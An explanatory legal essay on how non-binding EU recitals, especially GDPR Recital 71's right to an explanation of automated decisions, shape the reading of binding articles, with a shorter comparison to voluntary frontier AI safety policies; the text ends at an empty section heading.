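# Recitals, Articles and Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: When Non-Binding Text Carries Legal Weight

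## What are recitals, articles and voluntary safety frameworks?

A recital is a numbered paragraph that stands before the articles of a European Union law and gives the reasons for them. The articles, also called the operative text, create rights and duties, which a recital does not do on its own. In a voluntary safety policy, a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models, although no law requires the document. Recitals and safety policies both state aims without making them legal duties. Lawyers use the term soft law for rules and recommendations like these, which lack binding force but may still have legal or practical effects.

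The best-known European example concerns whether people can demand an explanation when software alone makes a decision about them, such as refusing a bank loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the 2016 law on the handling of personal data, mentions a right to such an explanation only once, in a recital.

### How an EU regulation is built

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012 version) sorts the EU's legal acts by their force. A regulation is "binding in its entirety" and applies directly in every member state. The GDPR is a regulation, so the same text applies to companies in Vienna and Lisbon. A directive binds each state only to a result and leaves the method to national authorities. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force. The phrase "in its entirety" distinguishes regulations from directives, and lawyers do not read it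 as making a regulation's recitals binding.

The *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, prescribes a fixed layout for EU regulations. The title comes first, then a preamble, the articles and, if needed, annexes. The preamble opens with citations, which begin "Having regard to" and name the source of the EU's power to act and the steps of the procedure. The recitals follow, introduced by the word "Whereas". The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has 99 articles and 173 recitals, and the recitals fill about a third of its 88 pages.

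Recitals are not binding, but a legal act must include them. Article 296 of the same treaty requires the act to state the reasons on which it is based, as EUR-Lex explains in *The European Union's secondary law*. According to the *Joint Practical Guide*, this rule is meant to let anyone affected find out why the institution used its powers, let the parties to a dispute defend their interests, and let the EU's judges review the act.

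Under the same manual, recitals must use non-mandatory language and contain no "normative provisions or political exhortations". In English, articles usually use "shall" where recitals use "should". Drafters must also leave out any recital that states that someone should take certain measures but gives no reason for them.

In practice, recitals do not always follow the manual. In *How to read EU legislation*, Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius, two law scholars at Radboud University, advise students to skip the preamble, start at Article 1, and go back to the recitals when the meaning of an article is in doubt. They add that when Parliament and the Council cannot agree on a controversial point, the two institutions sometimes compromise by mentioning it only in the recitals. Such a recital may not explain any article.

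### Who writes the law and who interprets it

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then negotiate and adopt the text together, as the Council describes in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing for the Parliament, stresses that the two must agree on an identical text. They usually reach agreement in trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. They negotiate the recitals as well as the articles, so a phrase that one side will not accept in an article can survive in a recital.

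Once the law applies, national courts handle most disputes about it. A national judge who is unsure what an EU provision means can send a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court. The judge must do so if the national court's decision can't be appealed and the case depends on an unclear point of EU law. The Court of Justice settles that point, and the national judge then decides the case. The Court's answer is final, and, as the Court explains in *About the Court of Justice*, other national courts must follow it in similar cases. Lawmakers who disagree with the Court's reading of a regulation have to amend it.

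In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-rating company. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR. The Court held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it was, provided the lender draws strongly on the score.

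### Article 22(3) beside Recital 71

That case concerned Article 22. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The second paragraph allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards come from Article 22(3), which is addressed to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Recital 71 has much of the same content. The Court quoted both texts in *OQ v Land Hessen*, and they compare as follows.

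| | Article 22(3), binding | Recital 71, not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the wording | "shall implement suitable measures" | "should be subject to suitable safeguards" |
| Information | Not listed | "specific information to the data subject" (the person whom the data concern) |
| A human | "human intervention on the part of the controller" | "human intervention" |
| A hearing | "to express his or her point of view" | The same words |
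| A challenge | "to contest the decision" | "to challenge the decision" |
| An explanation | Not listed | "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

The recital lists information and an explanation among its safeguards, but Article 22(3) mentions neither. Other operative provisions cover information. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, then at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* that Recital 71 was the only part of the law that explicitly mentioned a right to explanation.

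Wachter and colleagues use credit scoring to distinguish information about a system's logic from an explanation of a decision. Before it has scored anybody, a lender can describe how its system works in general: the types of data it considers, the categories it uses and the purpose of the score. Only after a decision can it tell an applicant which of her own data counted and how heavily each item weighed. The words "decision reached" in Recital 71 refer to this later explanation, which is also the most useful one to a refused applicant. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the articles granted a limited "right to be informed" about the system and no right to the reasons for an individual decision. In their view, Recital 71 would have required those reasons if it had been binding.

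Smaller differences in wording also matter. Article 22(3) introduces its list with "at least", so the three items are a minimum, and a lawyer can argue that "suitable" measures sometimes need to include more. Recital 71 begins its list with "In any case", which extends the safeguards to decisions authorised by law, which Article 22(3) does not cover. The recital's sentence on safeguards hardly belongs there by the drafting manual's standard, because it adds to the article's list instead of giving reasons for it.

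The wording could change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would restate when a company may make automated decisions for the purposes of a contract, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The GDPR part of the package had not reached trilogue by mid-October 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the Council agreed its negotiating position only on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The 2016 wording remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

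### Voluntary safety policies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing safety policies in 2023. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December. Governments encouraged the practice without legislating for it. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including a promise to test models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

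These documents have various names but a similar structure. The developer identifies capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give a novice real help in building a biological weapon. It describes how it will test for them and sets thresholds. It then states how it will respond when a model crosses one: by tightening security around the model, restricting its use and, in some versions, halting development or release. The document usually also includes a revision clause, which lets the company change or withdraw the commitment. Nobody negotiates these terms with the developer in the way that Parliament negotiates with the Council. A developer may also publish a compliance framework on the same risks to satisfy a law. The two kinds of document may look almost identical, but their legal positions differ.

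### Four effects a text can have

To call a text non-binding is to deny it one legal effect, and it may have others.

A text is binding if breaking it has a legal consequence. Article 22(3) is binding because a data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching it. A company breaches it if, for example, it relies on the contract or consent exception but gives the people it turns down no way to reach a human. Contracts are also binding, but generally only on the parties to them.

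A text can also carry interpretive weight, which means it guides how a binding text is read. The official notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe how this works for EU legislation. The reader starts with the words of the provision and, if they are clear, usually stops there. If they are ambiguous, the reader can look for the law's purpose in its recitals, which the notes distinguish from its substantive provisions. A recital therefore carries interpretive weight only where the wording of an article leaves room for interpretation.

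A voluntary safety policy can also be evidence of what its author knew or intended, even if it creates no legal duty. Suppose a developer writes in its policy that its next model might help an amateur to produce a pathogen, and that certain precautions would reduce the danger. If the company skips the precautions and somebody comes to harm, it will struggle to persuade a court that the danger was unforeseeable. Any duty in this example comes from the general law, such as negligence law.

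Lastly, a company may face a legal claim if its public statements are false. If a developer announces that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release but does not, customers or investors who believed the announcement may have a claim under the law on misleading statements. They do not need to show that the company had a duty to test. Statements about present practice are easier to challenge than promises, because a promise the company later breaks may have been sincere when it was made. This matters far more for companies than for lawmakers, who do not use recitals to sell anything.

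On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made, as it announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). For years before that, Recital 71 had seemed to illustrate the first of these effects. Parliament and the Council had put the explanation in an official law, with regulators to apply it and a supreme court to interpret it, but a refused applicant still seemed unable to insist on one because the text was in a recital and not an article. A developer's safety policy has none of those institutions behind it, so if nobody could enforce a right that lawmakers left out of the articles, promises that were never law would seem even harder to enforce. The ruling made the premise of that argument less secure.

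## What can a recital do in an EU court?

A recital cannot create a right or a duty by itself, but it can settle what an article means. The Court of Justice set out this distinction in a series of judgments, several of them about farm subsidies and cattle breeding. Because the Court wrote little theory in these cases, readers need the facts to understand what someone wanted a recital to do and why the Court agreed or refused.

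### Three failed arguments

In the 1970s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, paid traders to put beef into storage. A general regulation of 1968 required the meat to come from animals slaughtered no more than six days earlier. Three later aid programmes extended the limit to ten days. A fourth, from June 1976, had no article on the time limit, but the German version of its preamble contained a recital about adapting certain conditions, including the time limit. Casa, a German meat company, had stored some of its beef too late for the six-day limit, and the authorities wanted the aid back. A German court of first instance ruled for Casa, holding that the ten-day limit still applied.

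The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989) that the time limit was six days. It said that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule", but "it cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The 1976 regulation had no article on the time limit, so there was no rule for the recital to explain. The Court added that no other language version contained the recital, which made it poor evidence of what the drafters wanted, but the main reason would apply even if every version had contained it.

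Nine years later the Court considered a recital that seemed to contradict an article. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of four cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often need a Caesarean. An EU directive barred member states from restricting the semen of bulls that another member state had accepted after prescribed tests, and Belgium had accepted these. But according to the directive's fourth recital, "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided", and breeding bulls had to be free from hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether the recital allowed Sweden to make an exception.

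In *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998), the Court held that a recital could not support Sweden's exception to the directive, because a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the articles. It also found no conflict between the preamble and the articles, because the directive already used its prescribed tests to keep out hereditary defects. Either reason would have been enough to reject the exception.

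In the third case, a German company, Deutsches Milch-Kontor, exported cheese to Yugoslavia in January 1990, declaring it as Gouda, and collected an export refund, which covered the difference between Community prices and world prices. Five years later the customs office in Hamburg demanded the money back because, it said, the cheese was meant for processing. One recital stated that the level of refund "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption", and Germany's Federal Finance Court was unsure whether that excluded cheese meant for processing.

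In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), the Court repeated the rule from *Nilsson* and added that nobody can use a recital to interpret articles "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". The exporter could keep the refund if the German court found that its cheese matched one of the product codes in the regulation's annex. The Commission had tried to reconcile the texts by arguing that the recital, read as a whole, only used a minimum price to separate cheese for eating from rinds and waste. The Court did not need that argument. It also decided the case without an opinion from an Advocate General, a member of the Court who advises the judges before they rule.

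The limits on recitals do not always favour the same side. Casa wanted to use a recital to save its subsidy. In the other two cases, the Court's refusal to follow a recital protected private parties: the Swedish defendants and the cheese exporter.

### Reading an article with its reasons

The Court has also held that an article cannot be read in isolation from the reasons for it. Textilwerke Deggendorf (TWD), a Bavarian yarn maker, received state aid in the early 1980s that the Commission declared unlawful in 1986. TWD had not repaid it when Germany proposed new aid. In a 1991 decision, the Commission declared the new aid compatible with the common market (Article 1) but required Germany to withhold it until the old aid had been recovered (Article 2). TWD argued that the approval in Article 1 was unconditional, and that the reasons for a decision could not reverse its legal content.

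In *Textilwerke Deggendorf GmbH (TWD) v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), the Court held that the articles of an act are "indissociably linked" to the reasons given for them, so a court must read the two together. The Commission had explained in its reasons that the old and new aid together would give TWD an undue advantage. Its approval of the new aid therefore depended on repayment of the old aid, even though Article 1 contained no such condition.

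The principle is broad, but the reasons had a fairly modest role in that case. The condition was already in Article 2, and the reasons showed how the two articles fitted together. The act was also a decision by one institution about one company, while the recitals of a regulation like the GDPR are negotiated by institutions that may have wanted different things.

The Court has nevertheless applied the same principle to legislation. *The Court of Justice of the E.U.* (Petrić, 2023) quotes it from *Sturgeon*, a 2009 judgment on the EU regulation governing compensation for airline passengers. The articles expressly granted fixed compensation for cancelled flights but not for late ones. A recital mentioned long delays in describing the airlines' defence of extraordinary circumstances, and the Court inferred that lawmakers had linked long delays to compensation as well. It also relied on equal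 treatment, since both groups of passengers lose time. The judgment went much further than *TWD* and is hard to reconcile with the strictest statements in the cattle and cheese cases.

### Four questions to ask of a recital

The Court has never published a checklist, but its judgments suggest four questions for anyone who wants to rely on a recital.

1. Is there an article to interpret? A general word such as "consent" or "suitable" is enough. If the articles are silent on the subject, as in *Casa Fleischhandels*, the argument ends here.
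2. Does the wording of the article leave room? It may contain an undefined term or an open-ended list, or its relation to another article may be unclear.
3. Does the recital show the purpose of that article, or which of its possible meanings lawmakers intended? A recital on a neighbouring subject does not help.
4. Would the proposed reading contradict the text? An article may be open between two meanings while the recital points to a third that the words cannot bear.

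Judges do not always take these questions in order. The official notes to the United Kingdom's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* treat the second question as a condition that must be met before a reader turns to the recitals. The Court of Justice is less strict and often cites a recital to confirm a reading it has already reached from the words of an article. The Court may cite a recital whatever the answer to the second question, but that answer limits how much the recital can change.

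Petrić measured how often the EU Court of Justice argues from purpose in 102 cases that national courts sent to it between mid-2018 and 2020. The cases contained 135 questions of interpretation. The Court invoked the purpose of a provision in about two thirds of the questions, more often than it invoked the wording (57%). It usually took the purpose from the text of the act itself, either from an article or from the preamble. These figures do not measure how often a recital changed the answer. That would require examining whether the Court would have reached the same result in a given judgment without the recital.

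### Recital 32 and the pre-ticked box

In 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a prize draw on a German website. Below the entry form was a pre-ticked box for agreeing to cookies that tracked users' browsing for advertising. Users had to untick it to refuse the cookies. A federation of consumer organisations sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked whether leaving the box ticked could amount to consent.

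Recital 32 of the GDPR appears to settle whether a pre-ticked box counts as consent: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." In *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände — Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the Court cited that sentence and held that consent given through a pre-ticked box was invalid. The Court came close to treating the recital as a rule when it wrote that Recital 32 "expressly precludes" pre-ticked boxes.

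By then, the Court had already reached the same result under older law. The prize draw took place before the GDPR existed, so the judges began with two directives, from 1995 and 2002. The 2002 directive required that the user had "given his or her consent" to cookies, which suggests that the user must do something. The 1995 directive defined consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes and required it to be unambiguous. A website operator cannot tell whether a user who left a pre-ticked box unchanged meant to consent or never noticed the box. The 2002 directive's history supported the same reading, because lawmakers amended it in 2009 to replace a right to refuse cookies with a requirement of consent.

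The Court only then turned to the GDPR, starting with Article 4(11), which defines consent as a statement or "clear affirmative action" and so already rules out inaction. Planet49 would still have lost without Recital 32. The recital made the answer easier for a company designing a web form to find, but it added almost nothing to the law. The word "therefore" in Recital 32 presents the ban on pre-ticked boxes as a consequence of the definition.

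Another part of the judgment gives more support for adding to a list of safeguards. The German court had also asked what a website must tell users about its cookies. The 1995 directive listed information that users should receive "at least", and the list did not mention how long the cookies would last. The Court held that "at least" made the list open-ended. It added the duration because the article's stated aim was fair processing of users' data, which required telling them the duration. The Court did not rely on a recital for this, but its reasoning shows that a list introduced by "at least" can pass the second question. Article 22(3) also uses "at least" to introduce its safeguards.

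### Recital 150 and the size of a fine

A recital made more difference in a case about data protection fines. Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property group, held about 163,000 homes through its subsidiaries. The city's data protection authority found that the group was storing tenants' personal data, including tax and health insurance records, without a proper way to erase data it no longer needed. In 2019 the authority fined the parent company about €14.4 million.

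Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the turnover-based cap on fines applies "in the case of an undertaking". "Undertaking" could mean the single company that broke the law or, as in EU competition law, an economic unit that may consist of a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 4 defines the similar word "enterprise" as a natural or legal person engaged in economic activity, and a company could have argued from this that each legal person counts separately. But under Recital 150, when an authority fines an undertaking, the term "should be understood" as it is in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main competition rules.

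The choice between a company's own turnover and its group's can change the maximum fine by hundreds of millions of euros. Suppose a subsidiary with a turnover of €100 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €10 billion, and commits a breach in the higher band of fines. Four per cent of the subsidiary's turnover is €4 million, so the fixed ceiling of €20 million would apply. Four per cent of the group's turnover is €400 million, which would become the ceiling instead.

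The Court followed the recital in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). It held that an authority calculating a fine must use the competition-law concept, under Article 83 "read in the light of recital 150". As a supporting reason, the Court cited Article 83(1), which requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and said that only a fine that reflects real economic capacity can be all three. That argument favours counting the whole group, but those requirements alone would hardly have justified importing a definition from another field of law, so the result rested mainly on the recital.

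The Court used that sentence of Recital 150 only to calculate the maximum fine, not to decide liability. The Berlin court had also asked whether an authority can fine a company directly, without first attributing the breach to an identified person, and had suggested that the competition-law concept of an undertaking might provide the answer. The Court agreed that a direct fine was possible but based this on the articles alone. It held that the concept of an undertaking has no bearing on whether an authority may impose a fine, because Articles 58 and 83 regulate that question exhaustively.

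In February 2025 the Court confirmed its reading of Recital 150 in *ILVA*, a Danish case about a furniture retailer that belonged to a larger group. The dispute was about whose turnover determines the maximum fine, and the Court held that it is the turnover of the whole undertaking. Recital 150 contributed far more to this result than Recital 32 did to the result in *Planet49*, although the Court did not rely on either recital alone. Article 83 already contained the word "undertaking", and the Court used the recital to choose one of the word's possible meanings.

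### How much weight scholars would allow

Scholars disagree about how far this influence should go. Klimas and Vaiciukaite (2008) take a strict view in *The Law of Recitals In European Community Legislation*. In passages that Wachter and colleagues quote, they write that a recital has no effect by itself and cannot give anyone legitimate expectations, which EU law protects when people reasonably rely on an assurance from the authorities. The beef case shows how harsh this view can be. A German trader who read the German text of the 1976 regulation would have found a recital about changing the storage deadline, but the Court gave it no effect.

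Roberto Baratta accepts that recitals can explain a law's purpose and resolve ambiguities in its articles, but says they have no "autonomous legal effect". He adds that the Court does not, in principle, give effect to recitals drafted as rules. This fits the older cases better than the recent ones. The sentence on undertakings in Recital 150 is a definition that belongs with the others in Article 4, yet the Court gave it full effect when interpreting Article 83. A recital drafted as a rule can evidently have effect if it defines a term used in an article.

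On the other side, Wachter and colleagues cite Ugo Pagallo for the claim that secondary rules of law, such as recitals, can alter primary ones. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* rules this out if "alter" means overriding the words of an article. But Pagallo has a point if it means that a recital can change an article's practical consequences, such as the maximum fine for a subsidiary of a large group.

The best argument for a strict limit is legal certainty. Wachter and colleagues argue that courts may interpret the scope of a right only once its existence is beyond doubt. Otherwise an authority could fine a company for breaching a duty that no article had clearly imposed, which would conflict with the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. *Deutsche Wohnen* poses a problem for the broadest version of this argument, because a recital helped to raise the maximum penalty in that case. However, the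 recital did not create the offence, and companies could read the definition in the Official Journal before they broke any rule. A published recital arguably gives them better warning than a purpose that judges infer.

Long preambles can also let a lawyer reach any result by picking a suitable passage. Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General, warned against this game of "choose the recital you like" in a 2020 opinion. The case was about whether a directive on compensation for victims of violent crime required national schemes to cover victims with no cross-border connection. According to Petrić, the Court compared the wording of the relevant article with that of its neighbours, some of which expressly required a cross-border element, and concluded that the schemes had to cover these victims. Petrić also cites Bobek's observation that some cases seem to give recitals a higher status than interpretative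 guidance.

A recital's effect depends largely on how open the article is to interpretation, and lawyers can disagree about that. Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity in the minimum safeguards of Article 22(3) of the GDPR, and so no gap for Recital 71 to fill. But they conceded that a court might one day read "suitable measures" to include an explanation of an automated decision.

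## How did the right to an explanation end up in a recital?

The right to an explanation entered the drafts of the GDPR in 2013, when a committee of the European Parliament proposed putting it in an article. The national governments in the Council put the same words in a recital instead, and the final law followed the Council. Between 2016 and 2018, scholars argued about whether lawmakers had rejected the right or left it for the courts to develop.

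### The 1995 Directive and the Commission's proposal

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive whose Article 15 already restricted decisions that software makes alone. Wachter and colleagues point out that the only safeguard Article 15 mentioned was an opportunity for people to express their views. Another article entitled people to learn the logic involved in such decisions, but neither article expressly entitled them to an explanation of the result in their own case.

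In 2012 the Commission proposed a replacement in which Article 20 dealt with profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as health, reliability or performance at work. A company could use profiling for significant decisions about a contract if it either granted the person's request or provided suitable safeguards, "such as the right to obtain human intervention". A lender that approved a loan therefore didn't have to provide safeguards. Recital 58 listed human intervention and "specific information", but not an explanation. The proposal would also have let the Commission specify the safeguards later in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by a law. The Commission might have used that power to require explanations, but the proposal didn't oblige it to.

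### Parliament's article and the Council's recital

Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member, steered the proposal through Parliament as rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. In *COMP Article 20* (2013), a compromise text of 16 October, the committee deleted the Commission's power to specify safeguards and specified some itself in the same paragraph, Article 20(5). Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could no longer rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. It had to include human assessment, "including an explanation of the decision reached after such an assessment". A second sentence made both the assessment and the explanation part of the suitable safeguards.

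The committee tabled its report that November, and the full Parliament adopted its position in March 2014 with the paragraph intact. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2013), an official summary of the report, lists the explanation among the key amendments. The committee also wanted fines of up to €100 million or 5% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the regulation, so a company that withheld an explanation would have risked a large fine.

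The Council had meanwhile been preparing its own amendments to the Commission's proposal. The digital rights group EDRi's *Comparison of the Parliament and Council text* warns that the two sets of amendments do not formally refer to each other. But the Council's draft of December 2014 added to Recital 58 a right "to get an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The last nine words are identical to those in Parliament's Article 20(5), and the Council's drafters almost certainly took them from there and moved them to the recital.

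The Council also made the article's list of safeguards stricter. In the December draft, as Wachter and colleagues quote it, the words "such as" introduced human intervention, a chance to express a point of view and a right to contest the decision, so a company could have treated these as examples and chosen something else. By June 2015, when the governments agreed their negotiating position, the Council had changed "such as" to "at least", which made all three compulsory, but it had still left the explanation in the recital.

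The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), a table that its presidency prepared for the trilogue that November, shows the three institutions' texts in parallel columns. The three texts compare with the final law as follows.

| Text | Safeguards in the article | Safeguards in the recital |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | Human intervention, as an example | Specific information, human intervention |
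| Parliament, 2014 | Human assessment, an explanation | Specific information, human assessment |
| Council, June 2015 | At least human intervention, a hearing and a challenge | Specific information, human intervention, a hearing, an explanation and a challenge |
| Final law, 2016 | As in the Council's text | As in the Council's text |

The trilogue ended in December 2015, and the Council's version prevailed. Article 22(3) follows the Council's article almost word for word, and Recital 71 keeps the Council's reference to an explanation, with "obtain" in place of "get". Putting the explanation in a recital was therefore the Council's opening position, which Parliament accepted, and not a compromise devised in the trilogue.

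Parliament did better in the articles on information and access, which became Articles 13 to 15. The Council wanted companies to give "information concerning the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the final law uses Parliament's phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The drafts don't show whether Parliament gave up the explanation in one article in exchange for this stronger wording in three others. The Council removed the column of tentative compromises before it published the table, and the other columns don't include reasons for anyone's position.

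### What "such assessment" came to mean

In Parliament's article, "such assessment" plainly meant the human assessment that the same paragraph required. A person would examine the case and decide it, and the company would explain the decision. Because Parliament wanted a human assessment in every significant decision based on profiling, everyone affected would have been entitled to an explanation.

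The Council kept the phrase, but its recital has "human intervention" where Parliament's had "human assessment", so the word "such" no longer clearly refers to anything. The recital also now concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, which by definition no human has assessed before the company makes them.

Recital 71 can therefore be read in two ways. "Assessment" may still mean the human review, which the recital now calls "intervention". A refused loan applicant would then have to ask for a human review first, and the company would owe her an explanation only of the reviewer's decision. That explanation might disappoint her, since the reviewer could answer that he had checked her score and saw no reason to depart from it. Alternatively, "assessment" may mean the automated evaluation of the applicant, which the recital describes a few lines earlier. She could then ask how the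 software had arrived at the refusal, whether or not anybody had reviewed it.

The drafting history and the order of the safeguards both favour reading the assessment as a human one. The safeguards resemble the stages of an appeal: a person steps in, the applicant gives her side, the company explains its decision and she can still contest it. But the other reading makes the safeguards more useful, because an applicant who doesn't know why the software refused her has little to tell a reviewer. Wachter and colleagues took the recital to mean an explanation of a specific automated decision, and most of the academic debate followed that reading. If the phrase kept its original meaning, scholars were arguing about a slightly different right from the one Parliament proposed.

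### Does the right exist?

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, wrote in a workshop paper that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, which would let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They knew that the recitals were not law, and they also pointed to the safeguards in Article 22 and the "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14. They did little to show how these provisions together created a right, but journalists and public bodies soon repeated the claim.

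Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that the claim had conflated provisions with different purposes and legal force. A scorecard illustrates their distinction between describing a system and explaining a decision. A lender might give every applicant 500 points, add 10 for each year at the same address, subtract 80 for each recent missed payment, and refuse anyone below 520. An applicant with four years at her address and one recent missed payment scores 460, so the lender refuses her.

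An explanation of the decision, unlike a general description of the system, would tell her that the missed payment lowered her score by 80 points, and that without it she would have scored 540 and got the loan. A lender can normally give this explanation only after the decision. Wachter and colleagues allow an exception for simple models that a company fully discloses, such as this scorecard, because an applicant who knows the rules can work out the result in advance. She could not do that with a general description of a model that combines hundreds of variables.

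Wachter and colleagues based their argument about Articles 13 and 14 largely on timing. A company must provide the information these articles require when it collects data from the person, or usually within a month if it gets the data elsewhere. At that stage there is normally no decision to explain, so the company can describe only the system. The researchers added that both articles refer to Article 22(1) and (4) but not to the safeguards in Article 22(3), which makes it hard to combine the information duties and the safeguards into a single right.

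Article 15 is harder to dismiss in this way because it lets people ask for information about the processing of their data after a decision as well as before. Wachter and colleagues concluded that Article 15 covered only how a system works in general, based on how national laws and courts had applied the equivalent right under the 1995 Directive. That was a reasonable prediction, but Parliament had since added the word "meaningful" to the right.

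Later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles based their case on the word "meaningful". They called the reply by Wachter and colleagues an overreaction to Goodman and Flaxman, and argued that neither paper had properly examined the provisions that best supported the right. In their view, information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is unlikely to be an engineer, and should let her act on it, for example by contesting the decision under Article 22(3). If she cannot tell from the information whether she has a discrimination claim, the company has not told her enough. On this view, Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever it is called, and Recital 71 supports that reading but does not need to create the right.

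Selbst and Powles also rejected the strict separation between explaining a system and explaining its decisions. They did not want the law to prescribe one form of explanation, such as a list of the main factors, because a company might be able to explain a complex model usefully in another way. The scorecard partly supports them, because an applicant who has the full rules and her own data can work out why she was refused. The distinction matters much more with a more complex model, because a company could describe the system accurately and still leave the applicant with no idea why it refused her.

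The drafts support an argument against Selbst and Powles. Parliament proposed "meaningful information about the logic involved" for the articles on information and access, and an explanation of the decision for Article 20. If "meaningful information" had already included an explanation of the decision, Parliament would not have needed to propose both. But that argument is weaker if "such assessment" meant a human assessment, because Parliament may have wanted the first phrase to cover what the software did and the second to cover what the human reviewer decided. Lawmakers also repeat themselves often enough that redundancy is seldom conclusive.

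Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the answer mattered as much as the others supposed. In a 2017 article, they called a right to an explanation "Probably Not the Remedy You Are Looking For" because it placed the burden on individuals, few of whom have the time or expertise to challenge an algorithm. They saw more promise in requiring companies to examine their systems in advance, for example through impact assessments. Their argument is strongest in discrimination cases. A woman who learns why a lender refused her a loan still does not know how it treats thousands of other women, and she may need that comparison to prove her case.

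The right would also be narrow. Wachter and colleagues observed that even a binding Recital 71 would apply only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. They suggested that a company might avoid Article 22 by adding trivial human involvement. Selbst and Powles replied that this reading would leave the provisions almost without purpose, and cited draft guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities said that token involvement would not count. Even so, if a lender's staff genuinely reviewed each score, the decision would not be solely automated, and an applicant could not use these provisions to demand an explanation.

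### What the omission proves

Wachter and colleagues wrote that the omission of the explanation from Article 22 "appears to be intentional". The drafts largely support this. Parliament had proposed the right for an article, and the Council's drafters must have read the proposal, since they copied its words. They then revised the list in the article and made it compulsory without adding the explanation, so an oversight is very unlikely. A court might reasonably hesitate to read into the article words that Parliament had proposed for it and the Council had placed in a recital.

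The Council's intention is less clear. The Commission's proposal did not mention an explanation, so a government that opposed the idea altogether could have left Recital 58 alone. Instead, the Council added the explanation there, and Parliament and the Council kept it in the final law. They knew that courts use recitals to interpret articles. Perhaps some governments saw the sentence as a harmless concession to Parliament, while others wanted judges to take it into account. Parliament's negotiators may have accepted it because they wanted that too.

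The words "at least" also weaken the inference, because they leave the list in Article 22(3) open. The omission shows only that an explanation is not part of the minimum every company must provide. A court could still hold that "suitable measures" include an explanation in some cases, such as when an applicant cannot contest a refusal without one.

The explanation was only part of what the Council declined. Parliament's Article 20(5) would also have ended significant profiling decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required a human assessment in each case. For banks and insurers that process applications automatically, this would have been a much larger change than a duty to give reasons. The governments could have refused the paragraph because of the human assessment, without firmly objecting to an explanation.

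Finally, the inference applies only to Article 22, from which lawmakers omitted the words. It does not settle the meaning of Article 15, where they adopted Parliament's stronger wording. The drafts are good evidence that Parliament and the Council did not agree to require an explanation after every decision under Article 22, but weak evidence that they wanted to rule one out everywhere else in the law.

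Wachter and colleagues had conceded that courts might interpret "suitable measures" to include an explanation, although they called this "only one possible future". Their conclusion that the right did not exist therefore concerned the law as it stood in 2017. They expected any change to come through the safeguards in Article 22(3), but the Court of Justice eventually based the right on access to information under Article 15.

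## How did the Court of Justice make the right enforceable?

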